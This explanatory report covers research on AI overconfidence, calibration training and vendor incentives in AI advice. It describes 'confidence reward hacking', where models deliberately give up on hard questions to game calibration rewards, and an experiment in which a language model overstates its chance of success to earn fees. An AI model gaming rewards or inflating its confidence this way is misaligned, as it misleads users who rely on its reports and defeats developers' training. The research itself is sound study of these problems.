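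The researchers removed much of this bias without retraining the reward models. They measured how each model's activity differed between hedged and direct answers, then removed that difference whenever the model scored a text. Average accuracy on the general ranking test, which measures the models' main job, stayed at 70.1%. With the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions where they could identify the right answer, but scored hedged answers higher where they couldn't. The models therefore already contained information that could make their treatment of hedges more sensible.

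The hedge in this test expressed personal doubt, which people also penalise. Neither Leng and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues compared a plain answer with one such as "There's a 70% chance that it's X". Reward models might penalise a probability as little as the participants in the psychology experiments did, but the low scores for low confidence ratings give some reason to doubt it.

### Whether training passes the bias on

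A biased reward model doesn't necessarily produce a biased assistant. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the biases they found in reward models, and they point out that the starting model, the training algorithm and the way developers sample answers could all affect whether that happens.

Comparisons of models before and after preference training suggest that it may make them sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues studied three versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The original version and the one trained on example answers used more hedges than emphatic phrases, while the version trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of open models on common-sense questions. The models' stated confidence was spread fairly widely before preference training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

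Not every assistant follows the pattern. Six of the nine models in Zhou and colleagues' study used significantly more emphatic phrases than hedges, but Anthropic's Claude Instant and the smallest of Meta's Llama 2 models used more hedges. Ulmer and colleagues found that five commercial models ranged from using such wording perfectly to using more certain language on answers that were more often wrong. Preference training evidently allows large differences between products.

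The best causal evidence comes from changing the reward model and retraining the assistant. Leng and colleagues did this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They adjusted the reward models so that high stated confidence raised the scores of answers that raters had chosen and lowered the scores of answers they had rejected. Assistants trained with the adjusted reward models were better calibrated than those trained on the same prompts with the ordinary ones. On school mathematics problems, the typical gap between Llama's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than after standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher.

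Another version of the experiment kept the reward model unchanged and corrected its scores during training. The researchers removed the stated confidence from each answer, scored the rest and compared that score with a running average. If the score was one point above the average, a stated confidence of 90% raised the assistant's reward by 0.8 points. If it was one point below, the same confidence lowered the reward by 0.8 points. This also improved calibration.

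These experiments show that how a reward model scores confidence can change how confident an assistant says it is. They tested small models that stated their confidence as a number when asked, so they don't establish that a bias against verbal hedges has the same effect in ordinary conversation. They also don't show that the problem started with raters.

Overconfidence can also arise without raters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used various rewards to train small models to answer questions and state their confidence. Models that earned a point for each right answer and nothing for a wrong one generally ended up the most overconfident. That reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so training does nothing to correct overconfidence.

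Many commercial assistants go through both preference training and training on checkable answers, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributes to their overconfidence. One way to find out would be to reverse raters' choices in pairs where they rejected a hedged answer, then repeat the rest of the training unchanged. This would also test whether raters' dislike of hedges affects the finished assistant. Zhou and colleagues mention swapping labels as a possible remedy, but warn that it could introduce new biases.

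### Rewarding calibrated confidence, and how models game it

When developers can check the answers, they can reward calibration directly. The model gives an answer and a confidence level, and its reward depends on both. A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, seems like the natural choice.

Such a rule fails badly when used alone because a language model, unlike a weather forecaster, can influence what it forecasts. It can make a perfect forecast by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. When Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter open model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on all four sets of questions.

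An obvious repair is to add a point for each right answer and subtract the Brier score multiplied by some weight *k*. With stated confidence *c*, a right answer then earns 1 − *k*(1 − *c*)² and a wrong one earns −*kc*². If the model has probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

*p* − *kp*(1 − *p*)

Whether the model can game the reward depends on *k*. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns zero. When *k* is 1, the expression simplifies to *p*², which is never negative and rises with *p*, so the model always does best by giving its best answer. When *k* is 2, it becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below 50%, so the model would then do better to answer wrongly on purpose. For example, if the model has a 30% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns 0.09 on average when *k* is 1 but loses 0.12 when *k* is 2.

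Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they observed it in training. In one test, models answered questions using a set of passages from which the researchers had randomly removed two. A model trained only for correctness got 62.7% of the easy questions and 21.0% of the hard ones right. With *k* set to 2, those figures fell to 53.0% and 9.6%. The model lost about a sixth of its right answers on the easy questions and more than half on the hard ones, as one would expect if it was giving up on questions it was unlikely to get right.

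The same reward drove accuracy almost to zero on one mathematics dataset and barely affected it on another. The researchers leave open what determines whether a model discovers the trick. Some of the answers marked wrong were fairly harmless, because the marking counted abstentions as errors. Sometimes the model wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of zero. A user would much prefer that to a false answer, but would also lose answers that the model could have got right.

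Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming, and their result is related to the penalties that Kalai and his co-authors proposed for benchmarks. Kalai's rule penalizes an error by *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a confidence threshold. If we apply the rule to one answer at every possible threshold, the model counts as having answered wherever *t* is below its stated confidence *c*, and as having abstained everywhere else. When each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the total is 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which is the reward with *k* set to 1. A wrong answer never scores above zero at any threshold, so its total can't be above zero either. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward of this kind that is safe from gaming is a weighted sum over thresholds, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers.

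In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with that same reward on factual questions. The typical gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 38.3 percentage points to 4.9, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of its wrong answers in which it stated more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a warning flag whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the flag and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned 0 with the flag and lost 2 without it. Fein and colleagues would want a reward model to rank the four outcomes in this order. If *p* is the chance of being right, an unflagged answer earns 7*p* − 2 on average and a flagged one earns 3.5*p*, so flagging raises the average score when *p*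 is below about 57%.

Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried a flag rose from 38.0% to 58.7% after training. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but part of that gain probably came from better formatting. The model included the required final answer line in 58.9% of its responses before training and 99.9% afterwards. If a developer then trained the same model on open-ended requests with an uncorrected reward model, the flags might well disappear, because the reward model would score the same wrong answer higher without a flag.

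## Why an adviser paid for being used overstates its confidence

Test scores and raters' preferences affect an adviser mostly before it goes on sale. Once people are using it, the company behind it may also earn money each time somebody relies on it. The company can then profit when the adviser overstates its confidence, even if the adviser's internal confidence is accurate.

This overstatement is strategic rather than mistaken. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time but says it is 90% confident. If its internal confidence is also 90%, it is mistaken, and better calibration would help. If its internal confidence is 75% and it says 90% because that brings in more work, it is misreporting a figure it already has right. Training an assistant to increase revenue or engagement could produce this behavior without anyone planning it.

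In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study strategic overstatement with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. They then put a language model in the adviser's place.

### The players and their payoffs

The game has two players, a user with a series of tasks and an AI adviser that offers to do them, such as a programmer and a coding assistant. For each task, the adviser privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports one of the two to the user. The user either does the task herself, which takes effort but always works, or pays the adviser a fee to attempt it. The adviser earns the fee whether or not it succeeds.

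Advisers differ in honesty and ability, neither of which the user can see. Honest advisers always report their true chance of completing a task, while strategic ones report whatever earns the most in fees. Able advisers get a larger share of tasks that they are likely to complete. The user starts with beliefs about the adviser's honesty and ability, and revises both after each round.

She finds out whether the adviser would succeed at a task only if she delegates it, so she never learns whether its reports were right about the tasks she does herself.

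Suppose a finished task is worth $10 to the user, and the effort costs her $6 if she does it herself or $2 if she delegates it to the adviser. Doing it herself leaves her with $4. If the adviser's chance of success is *p*, delegating leaves her with 10*p* − 2 dollars on average, so delegating is better when *p* is above 60%. Half of her tasks are easy for the adviser, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 30% success rate.

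| Adviser | User's average from an easy task | User's average from a hard task | User's average overall | Adviser's average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | $7 | $4 (she does it herself) | $5.50 | $1 |
| Always claims 90%, and she delegates | $7 | $1 | $4 | $2 |
| No adviser | $4 | $4 | $4 | none |

An honest adviser makes the user $1.50 per task better off than if she never delegated. An adviser that always claims 90% confidence doubles its own income, but the user loses that whole gain because she can no longer use its reports to decide which tasks to keep.

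### Why honest reporting breaks down

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic advisers is not an equilibrium in either round of a two-round game. This means that if the advisers reported honestly, some player could do better by changing only their own behavior. The proof for the first round assumes that the players won't settle on a final-round outcome when another would leave both better off.

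Suppose the user is sure that every report is honest, and a strategic adviser gets a task with a 30% chance of success. If it reports 30%, it earns nothing, and the user thinks a little less of its ability. If it reports 90%, it earns $2. It will probably fail, but the user expects one in ten tasks reported at 90% to fail, so she blames bad luck. The adviser loses nothing by bluffing, so it bluffs, and the user's belief that every report is honest is false. In the last round, the adviser has no future business to lose, so it has even less reason to be honest.

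The problem is older than AI. Economists use "cheap talk" for messages that don't directly affect the sender's payoff and that the listener can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's in effect reveals only a broad range in which the truth lies. The closer their interests, the more the speaker can convey. In the example, the two players' interests coincide on easy tasks, where both gain from delegation, and conflict on hard ones.

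Reputation might bring the adviser's interests closer to the user's. In *Managerial Incentive Problems*, Holmström (1999) analysed managers whose future wages depend on how able they appear today, an incentive economists call career concerns. This incentive can help or harm the employer, depending on how closely appearing able matches doing good work. An AI adviser that needs repeat business has a similar incentive.

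### When reputation limits bluffing

Concern for its reputation can keep a strategic adviser from bluffing only if the user already suspects some bluffing, because only then does she treat a failure as evidence of dishonesty. The size of this effect depends on how much trust she can lose before she stops delegating.

In the example, suppose that half of advisers are honest, that the strategic ones always claim 90%, and that all are equally able. A task reported at 90% then succeeds 70% of the time, so the user delegates. If it fails, her belief that the adviser is honest drops from 50% to 11%. But another claim of 90% would still imply a 62% chance of success, so she would delegate again. A strategic adviser therefore keeps its customer whether the task succeeds or fails, so it bluffs on every hard task.

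Now suppose that only 40% of tasks are easy. A claim of 90% then implies a 64% chance of success, which is still enough for the user to delegate. A success would leave her willing to delegate again, but a failure would lower the probability she gives to the adviser being honest to 8%. The next claim of 90% would then imply only a 55% chance of success, so she would stop delegating. Bluffing on a hard task therefore earns today's fee but carries a 70% risk of losing the next one. An adviser that values today's fee at more than 70% of the next will bluff on every hard task.

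A more patient adviser will bluff less often, but it won't stop altogether. If it stopped, the user would go back to blaming failures on bad luck, and the adviser could again bluff without consequence. In the first round of the example, it bluffs on about one hard task in ten, just often enough that a single failure leaves her undecided about whether to delegate again. Making the adviser even more patient doesn't lower this rate. It only changes how often she delegates again after a failure. In the last round, the adviser bluffs on every hard task.

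In this example, reputation removes about nine-tenths of the first-round bluffing, but only because the user's trust is easily lost. The more firmly she believes an adviser is honest, the more readily she blames bad luck when its advice fails, so the advisers she trusts most can bluff with the least risk.

In the model, strategic advisers understate their confidence only in unusual conditions. They would report low confidence on an easy task only if the user took a low report to be at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest advisers always report high confidence on easy tasks, so strategic advisers can reverse the meaning of the reports only if they outnumber honest ones. In these equilibria, strategic advisers report low confidence on easy tasks and high confidence on some hard ones. The user is then likely to turn down those hard tasks and never see them fail.

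Overstatement dominates partly because the adviser is paid for being used. Arghal and colleagues contrast their Confidence Game with an earlier model by Camara and Dupuis, in which an expert earns only through reputation. That expert tends to advise people not to act, because people who don't act have less evidence for judging the advice. In the Confidence Game, an adviser who discourages the user loses a fee.

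### A language model told its true chances

Arghal and colleagues tested the idea on gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025. The prompt described the game and gave the model its true chance of success on the current task, which was either 85% or 15%. The user would gain from delegating only if the chance was above 60%. Because the model was given the correct figure, a false report couldn't result from misjudging its own ability.

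The researchers varied the user's beliefs about the model's honesty and ability, and how much the current fee counted compared with the next. In each of the 100 resulting situations, the model made 20 decisions about an easy task and 20 about a hard one. Before each decision, it had to estimate what each report would earn in this round and the next.

The model claimed 85% confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones. It bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 of the 100 situations. In the 16 situations where the user would trust a high report and the current fee mattered most, the theory predicts a bluff on every hard task, but the model bluffed on 72% of them.

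The shortfall in bluffing seems to come from overly pessimistic estimates of the user's behavior rather than from reluctance to bluff. When the user was certain to accept a high report, the model estimated a 68% chance, on average, that she would. Even when its next fee was safe, it estimated that it would earn less than half of that fee. When its estimates favored one report, it sent that report 95% of the time. A model that predicted its users' behavior more accurately might therefore bluff more.

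The prompt strongly encouraged this behavior by telling the model that it was strategic, that a strategic adviser's report need not match the truth, and that it should maximise its payoff. The result shows that a model given those instructions can work out that bluffing increases its payoff. It doesn't show that a commercial assistant would bluff without such instructions, or that training on revenue would teach it to bluff.

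Bluffing was common under all five versions of the prompt, but the rate depended on the wording, ranging from 56% to 86% of hard tasks. The headline figure is the lowest of these rates. The researchers excluded the rate from a sixth version, which gave the payoffs but not the user's aims, because the model often assumed that a dishonest adviser had to report the opposite of the truth.

In a second test, the model could state any confidence from 0 to 100% and wasn't told its chances. It answered 478 multiple-choice mathematics questions both normally and as a strategic adviser in the game, some of them several times. In the game, its average confidence rose from 82.2% to 85.8%, while its accuracy fell from 72.6% to 66.5%. The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points.

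Nearly two-thirds of that increase came from the model's answers getting worse, which the researchers couldn't explain, so the doubling overstates the effect of bluffing. The change in how much the model's confidence differed between right and wrong answers is better evidence of bluffing. On average, the model was 28.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident in the game, where more than half of its reports were exactly 100%.

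The theory assumes that an adviser knows its own chances of success, but real models may not know them well. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted wording that expressed either confidence or doubt into models' reasoning about the same problems. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the models handed the work to a tool more often after the doubtful wording, by a median of 21 percentage points. Whether a model changed course on a problem was only weakly related to whether it could solve that problem unaided. If models judge their own competence this poorly, some of what looks like strategic overstatement will be honest error.

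### What a wary user can recover

Arghal and colleagues calculated how the bluffing they measured would affect a user who took every report at face value. She would lose 68% of what she would gain from having an honest adviser rather than none. With the other prompts, she would lose up to 85%.

A user who knew how often strategic advisers bluff could recover only 29% of that loss, reducing it from 68% of the gains to about 48%. She couldn't recover the rest because she can't tell which high reports are bluffs.

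If the success rate on hard tasks in the example falls from 30% to 10%, an honest adviser still gives the user $5.50 on average, because she does the hard tasks herself. If the adviser always claims 90% and she believes it, she averages $3, less than the $4 she would get working alone. If she knows that it always claims 90%, she can ignore it and get the $4. Ignoring it recovers $1 of the $2.50 she lost, but she still can't tell which tasks are easy enough to be worth delegating.

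Wariness can also leave a user worse off. The 29% figure assumes that she is right about how many advisers are honest and able. If all advisers are strategic and more than 73% are able, a user who knows how they report but underestimates their ability does worse than one who believes everything they say, because she turns down too much useful help. If fewer than 64% are able, the user who believes everything would be better off with no adviser.

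The 68% is less certain than the bluffing rate. The researchers measured the model's reports only for the first round and assumed that strategic advisers bluff on every hard task in the second. That assumption accounts for about two-thirds of the loss. They also assumed that less able advisers bluff at the same rate as a model told that it was able. When they checked this with one of the other prompts, a model told that it was less able bluffed on 11 percentage points fewer of the hard tasks.

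### What could restore honest reports

Most relationships with an adviser last longer than two rounds. Arghal and colleagues use the second round to represent all future business, which leaves out what a user can learn by tracking the adviser's record. A single failure after the adviser claims 90% confidence could be bad luck, but 40 failures in 100 such claims would suggest that it overstates its confidence. The user in their model also never delegates just to learn about the adviser, as a more far-sighted user might.

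Comparing an adviser's stated confidence with how often it turns out to be right works much better against large overstatements than small ones. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) shows that the number of outcomes needed to detect an overstatement is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Detecting an overstatement of twenty percentage points takes on the order of 25 outcomes, while detecting one of five points takes about 400. A company that uses a coding assistant every day could collect that many, but someone who asks a chatbot about one mortgage would have to pool results with many other users.

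Concern for reputation can even do harm. In a model by Ely and Välimäki that Arghal and colleagues cite, customers learn about a mechanic only by hiring him, and his efforts to look good can lead them to stop hiring him.

Penalties for inaccuracy can protect the user without making the adviser honest. Lovén and Tarkoma analyse an adviser that faces a proper scoring rule but also gains when its report persuades the user to approve its plan. In their example, the adviser gains 0.09 from approval and loses the square of the amount by which it overstates the plan's chance of success. The user wants to approve any plan with at least a 40% chance. If she approves every plan reported at 40% or more, the adviser gains by claiming 40% whenever the plan's chance is between 10% and 40%.

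She can solve this by raising the bar to 70%. An adviser whose plan has a 40% chance of success must then overstate it by 0.3 to win approval. The penalty for that is 0.3² = 0.09, exactly what approval is worth to the adviser. If the chance is lower, the penalty exceeds the gain. She therefore approves exactly the plans she should, although every adviser whose plan has between a 40% and 70% chance claims 70%.

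Ordinary users would struggle to apply this remedy. They would need to know how much the adviser values approval compared with accuracy, and they would have to stick to the higher bar. If approval were worth more than 0.36 in this example, even a bar of 100% would let bad plans through. Somebody would also have to find out how rejected plans would have turned out, or the penalty couldn't apply to them. Anyone else who believed the reported 70% would still be misled.

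Making the adviser's pay independent of the user's decision works better in theory. According to Lovén and Tarkoma, a proper scoring rule is enough to make honest reporting the adviser's best strategy if its other earnings are the same whatever it reports. A flat subscription nearly meets this condition, but only until the customer decides whether to renew.

Competition among advisers doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. If every adviser overstates by the same amount, comparing them won't reveal it. Lovén and Tarkoma note that when a user sets a confidence threshold, suspiciously many reports will fall exactly on it, and that she could detect this with enough advisers. But detection doesn't discourage bluffing unless she can punish it. *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* reports experiments in which competition for customers made human advisers more overconfident. Contests that reward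 unusual forecasts can distort advice in another way.

Independent checks help most when they give the user information that the adviser otherwise controls. The user already sees whether delegated tasks succeed. If she also had a second opinion on a task's difficulty before deciding whether to delegate it, bluffing would be much less useful. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models in which listeners can verify information, so a speaker can withhold it but not lie about it. A reliable second opinion would bring AI advice closer to those models.

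There is some evidence that checks protect users. *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which 180 participants could accept an AI recommendation or pay to verify it. Participants verified more often when they received feedback after every item and a score for their own decisions. Arghal and colleagues report that they also accepted about half as many wrong recommendations without checking. The AI reported uncertainty the same way throughout, so the study didn't test whether an adviser that expects checks would overstate its confidence less.

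## What vendors claim, who pays them and which warnings they drop

A hospital buying an AI adviser has to judge it before seeing much of its record, so it depends on what the vendor chooses to tell it. Vendors can gain by exaggerating a product's accuracy, taking money from companies with a stake in the advice, and leaving out warnings that might put users off. The evidence for these practices is uneven. One company has admitted that a drug maker's money shaped its software's advice. In the best-known dispute over an accuracy claim, the vendor settled while denying any wrongdoing. Researchers have measured a steep fall in medical disclaimers, but nobody outside the companies knows why.

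### Accuracy figures that buyers can't check

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement over this and similar claims. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024), at least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's products and may have been deceived by its figures, which were "likely inaccurate".

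No court tested that allegation. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces paid no penalty, denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate. The attorney general's announcement gave no corrected rate, so the true figure could be slightly above 1 in 100,000, far above it or, as Pieces insists, below it.

The settlement mostly concerns disclosure. According to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024), if Pieces advertises a figure like this one, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it. The law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also tell customers what its products are for, what risks it knows of and which kinds of misuse make errors more likely. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask for early release after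 one.

A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that Pieces looks for errors by selecting summaries at random, having a second AI flag any that may contain a severe hallucination, and having a doctor review the flagged ones. The resulting rate leaves out any severe errors the second AI misses, so if it misses half of them, the true rate is about twice the measured one. The rate also depends on how Pieces distinguishes severe errors from milder ones, and the company points out that the industry has no standard for this.

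A hospital could not realistically check the figure for itself. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe errors in *n* summaries would be (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*, which doesn't fall below 5% until *n* reaches about 300,000. A hospital would therefore have to review about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was as low as advertised. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. If it reviewed 1,000 and found none, it could rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000, 300 times the advertised ceiling. Pieces was in a much better position to know the rate, since it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

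Workado sold software that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, which a teacher might consult before accusing a student of cheating. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Workado had advertised 98% accuracy when independent testing on general-purpose writing found 53%. According to the FTC, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Workado settled, and the FTC's final order bars it from making claims about the accuracy of its detectors without reliable evidence.

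The lawyer Fleischaker (2026) reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that the FTC brought more than a dozen cases in 2025 over exaggerated or invented AI capabilities. Many recent cases concern claims made to businesses, so the rules against deception protect hospitals and firms as well as consumers. Companies may pay only a small part of a penalty. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small businesses about growth, earnings and refunds. A court order set a judgment of $18 million, but the defendants will hand over $50,000 because they couldn't pay the full amount, according to CFO Dive.

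In 2026 states began to sue OpenAI over how it presents ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and diagnose mechanical problems, and social media posts that promote it for managing health care. Florida alleges that these advertisements don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. Eight more states sued in October, including Iowa, which alleges that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). California sued in November over allegedly deceptive safety claims (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026).

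These are all allegations. OpenAI answered the October suits by pointing to its protections for children and calling for industry-wide policies. Anyone can check the advertisements for the caveats Florida says are missing, but proving that the omission led people to trust bad advice would be much harder.

### Whether accurate labels would help buyers

In what economists call a market for lemons, after the American slang for bad used cars, buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, so they will pay only what an average product is worth to them. That may be too little for the sellers of good products, who then leave, and average quality falls. Forcing vendors to publish accurate figures could stop this, but only if buyers use the figures well.

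Erlei, Cau and colleagues tested this with 330 participants in *When Life Gives You AI* (2026). Each participant made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins (about 10 cents) for each right answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones only 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

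Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label of roughly 65% or 90%. The researchers gave a third of the bad systems the 90% label too, to imitate products that do well on a published test but fail on new cases. Workado's product fits this description in the FTC's account, which says the model was trained on academic writing but sold for use on all kinds of text.

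The table shows how often a participant could expect a right answer from a randomly picked system and from one labelled 90%. The last column gives the measured benefit of showing the labels, converted from coins.

| Bad systems | Picked at random | Picked among those labelled 90% | Extra right answers per ten decisions when participants saw labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% | 1.2 |
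| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

The labels helped people who delegated choose better systems, but did not make people delegate more often. When nine of the ten systems were bad, even the 90% label was a poor guide, because three of the four systems that carried it were bad. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right unaided, so participants in that market would have done better to ignore the AI systems, but many kept delegating.

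In the same market, 30 other participants also saw a rating of each system's data quality, which let them identify the one good system with certainty. They got about three more right answers for every ten decisions than people who saw only names. Yet they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions. Delegating all of them would have earned them 147 more coins on average, or about five more right answers out of 30.

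This is under-reliance on a large scale, even though no vendor had misled anyone. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have overrated their own judgement, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the systems. The group was small, and all its members faced a market full of bad products. That may have made them unusually wary, and buyers might delegate more readily where most systems are good.

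The experiment also had no real sellers. The researchers set the prices and assigned the labels, so it can't show how vendors would respond to a disclosure rule. A rule that required only an accuracy figure would encourage vendors to publish whichever test result was most flattering. Requiring them to disclose how they arrived at the figure, as Texas did with Pieces, makes that harder.

### Payments from drug companies

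Outside money was changing software's advice before today's chatbots existed. In January 2020 the US Department of Justice announced that Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that supplied doctors with software for patients' records, would pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations. The software showed doctors alerts recommending steps in a patient's care. Practice Fusion admitted that it had solicited and received a payment from an opioid maker in return for using the software to influence prescriptions. The payment of nearly $1 million bought an alert about pain meant to get doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids.

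Practice Fusion's admission covers the opioid alert. The civil settlements also resolved allegations about payments from other drug companies, but the company did not admit those allegations in the same way.

Unlike the fee-earning adviser in the formal model, Practice Fusion took money from a company that wanted one kind of treatment prescribed more often. The alert only had to look like ordinary clinical guidance to serve that purpose, since doctors can't allow for a payment that nobody has disclosed. It didn't need to exaggerate its certainty.

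Advertising is more open, because doctors can usually recognize it. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature, is free for them and earns revenue from advertising. In a June 2026 Viewpoint in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nina Singh and Michelle Mello argued that targeted advertisements in such tools can influence doctors, especially when they are frequent and appear next to related clinical questions. According to the summary on Populer, they accept that advertising gives access to doctors whose institutions don't pay for a subscription. They want tools to label advertisements, separate them clearly from answers and strictly limit targeting based on what a doctor has just asked. They also want health systems and professional bodies to provide oversight.

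EBSCO goes further and urges doctors to avoid any clinical tool that carries drug advertisements. It objects to advertisements that pop up while a doctor waits for an AI-generated answer, and compares them with the sponsored lunches and branded pens that drug companies once used to court doctors. It also cites guidance that medical journals shouldn't sell advertisements intended to appear beside editorial content about the same product. EBSCO sells DynaMed, a competing clinical reference, so it would gain if doctors took this advice. Its historical parallels are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but they aren't evidence about OpenEvidence's answers.

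OpenEvidence's founder and chief executive, Daniel Nadler, has replied to academic critics of clinical AI in general. In a July 2026 news report reposted by the Connecticut Hospital Association (2026), he describes the tension as one "between academia and doctors" and says academics are trying to regain power over which tools doctors use. The same report describes companies using independent studies to attack each other, which is a reason to check who benefits from a critical finding. Neither point answers the objection to advertising.

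Nobody appears to have shown that advertising changes OpenEvidence's answers. The independent tests so far have looked at accuracy. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well it judged the urgency of invented cases. On the clear-cut cases, it underrated the urgency of 12.5% of emergencies, compared with 51.6% in an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant for consumers. It also recommended too much care for 68.0% of the patients who could have stayed at home. These errors lean towards caution, but the test didn't examine the choice between competing drugs, where an advertiser would have most to gain.

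In another comparison, general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic beat OpenEvidence on every measure, according to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*. They also beat UpToDate Expert AI, which is part of a subscription reference service, so advertising is not needed to explain why a specialised clinical tool did worse.

To test directly whether advertising changes OpenEvidence's answers, researchers could ask it the same questions before and during a drug's campaign, and compare how often it recommended that drug and a similar drug without a campaign. Even if the answers didn't change, the advertisements beside them could affect what doctors prescribe. Researchers would need prescribing records to find out.

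### The decline of medical disclaimers

Vendors have a reason to drop warnings that can make a product less appealing, but also a reason to keep them, because warnings can protect vendors in court. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured whether AI companies have kept or dropped such warnings. They asked 17 language models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, based on common internet searches, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer if it stated that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

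The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each year's average depends on which companies' models it includes. But the rate also fell within companies, from 16.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5, and from 7.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

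Sharma and colleagues also showed models 1,500 medical images and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure doesn't match their own results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, gave disclaimers on 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. The average across the four models is about 10%, which is still a fall from 19.6% but a much smaller one than reported.

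The researchers reached all the models through programming interfaces rather than the apps that patients use, so they didn't count any notice that an app displays around the answer. They also didn't count advice to see a doctor, and counting it makes a large difference. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) describes a study that did. In July 2025, Reis and co-workers gave four models 227 questions from real patients and had GPT-4o grade the 908 answers, after comparing its grades with those of two doctors. In 97% of the answers, the model advised consulting a professional, at least if symptoms persisted or got worse.

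xAI's Grok 3 appears in both studies. It gave none of Sharma and colleagues' disclaimers, yet 89% of its answers in the later study told the patient to see a doctor, often urgently. The questions differed, but the likeliest explanation is that models stopped describing their own limits and kept recommending doctors. For a worried patient, the recommendation is probably more useful.

The models also recommended urgent care more often as the patient's condition became more serious, and only four of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions failed to tell the patient plainly to see a doctor. But more than half of the answers to low-urgency questions also told the patient to see a doctor, when self-care or a delayed visit would have been enough. The study didn't check whether the medical advice itself was right. Two of its authors report working for the drug company Pfizer outside this research.

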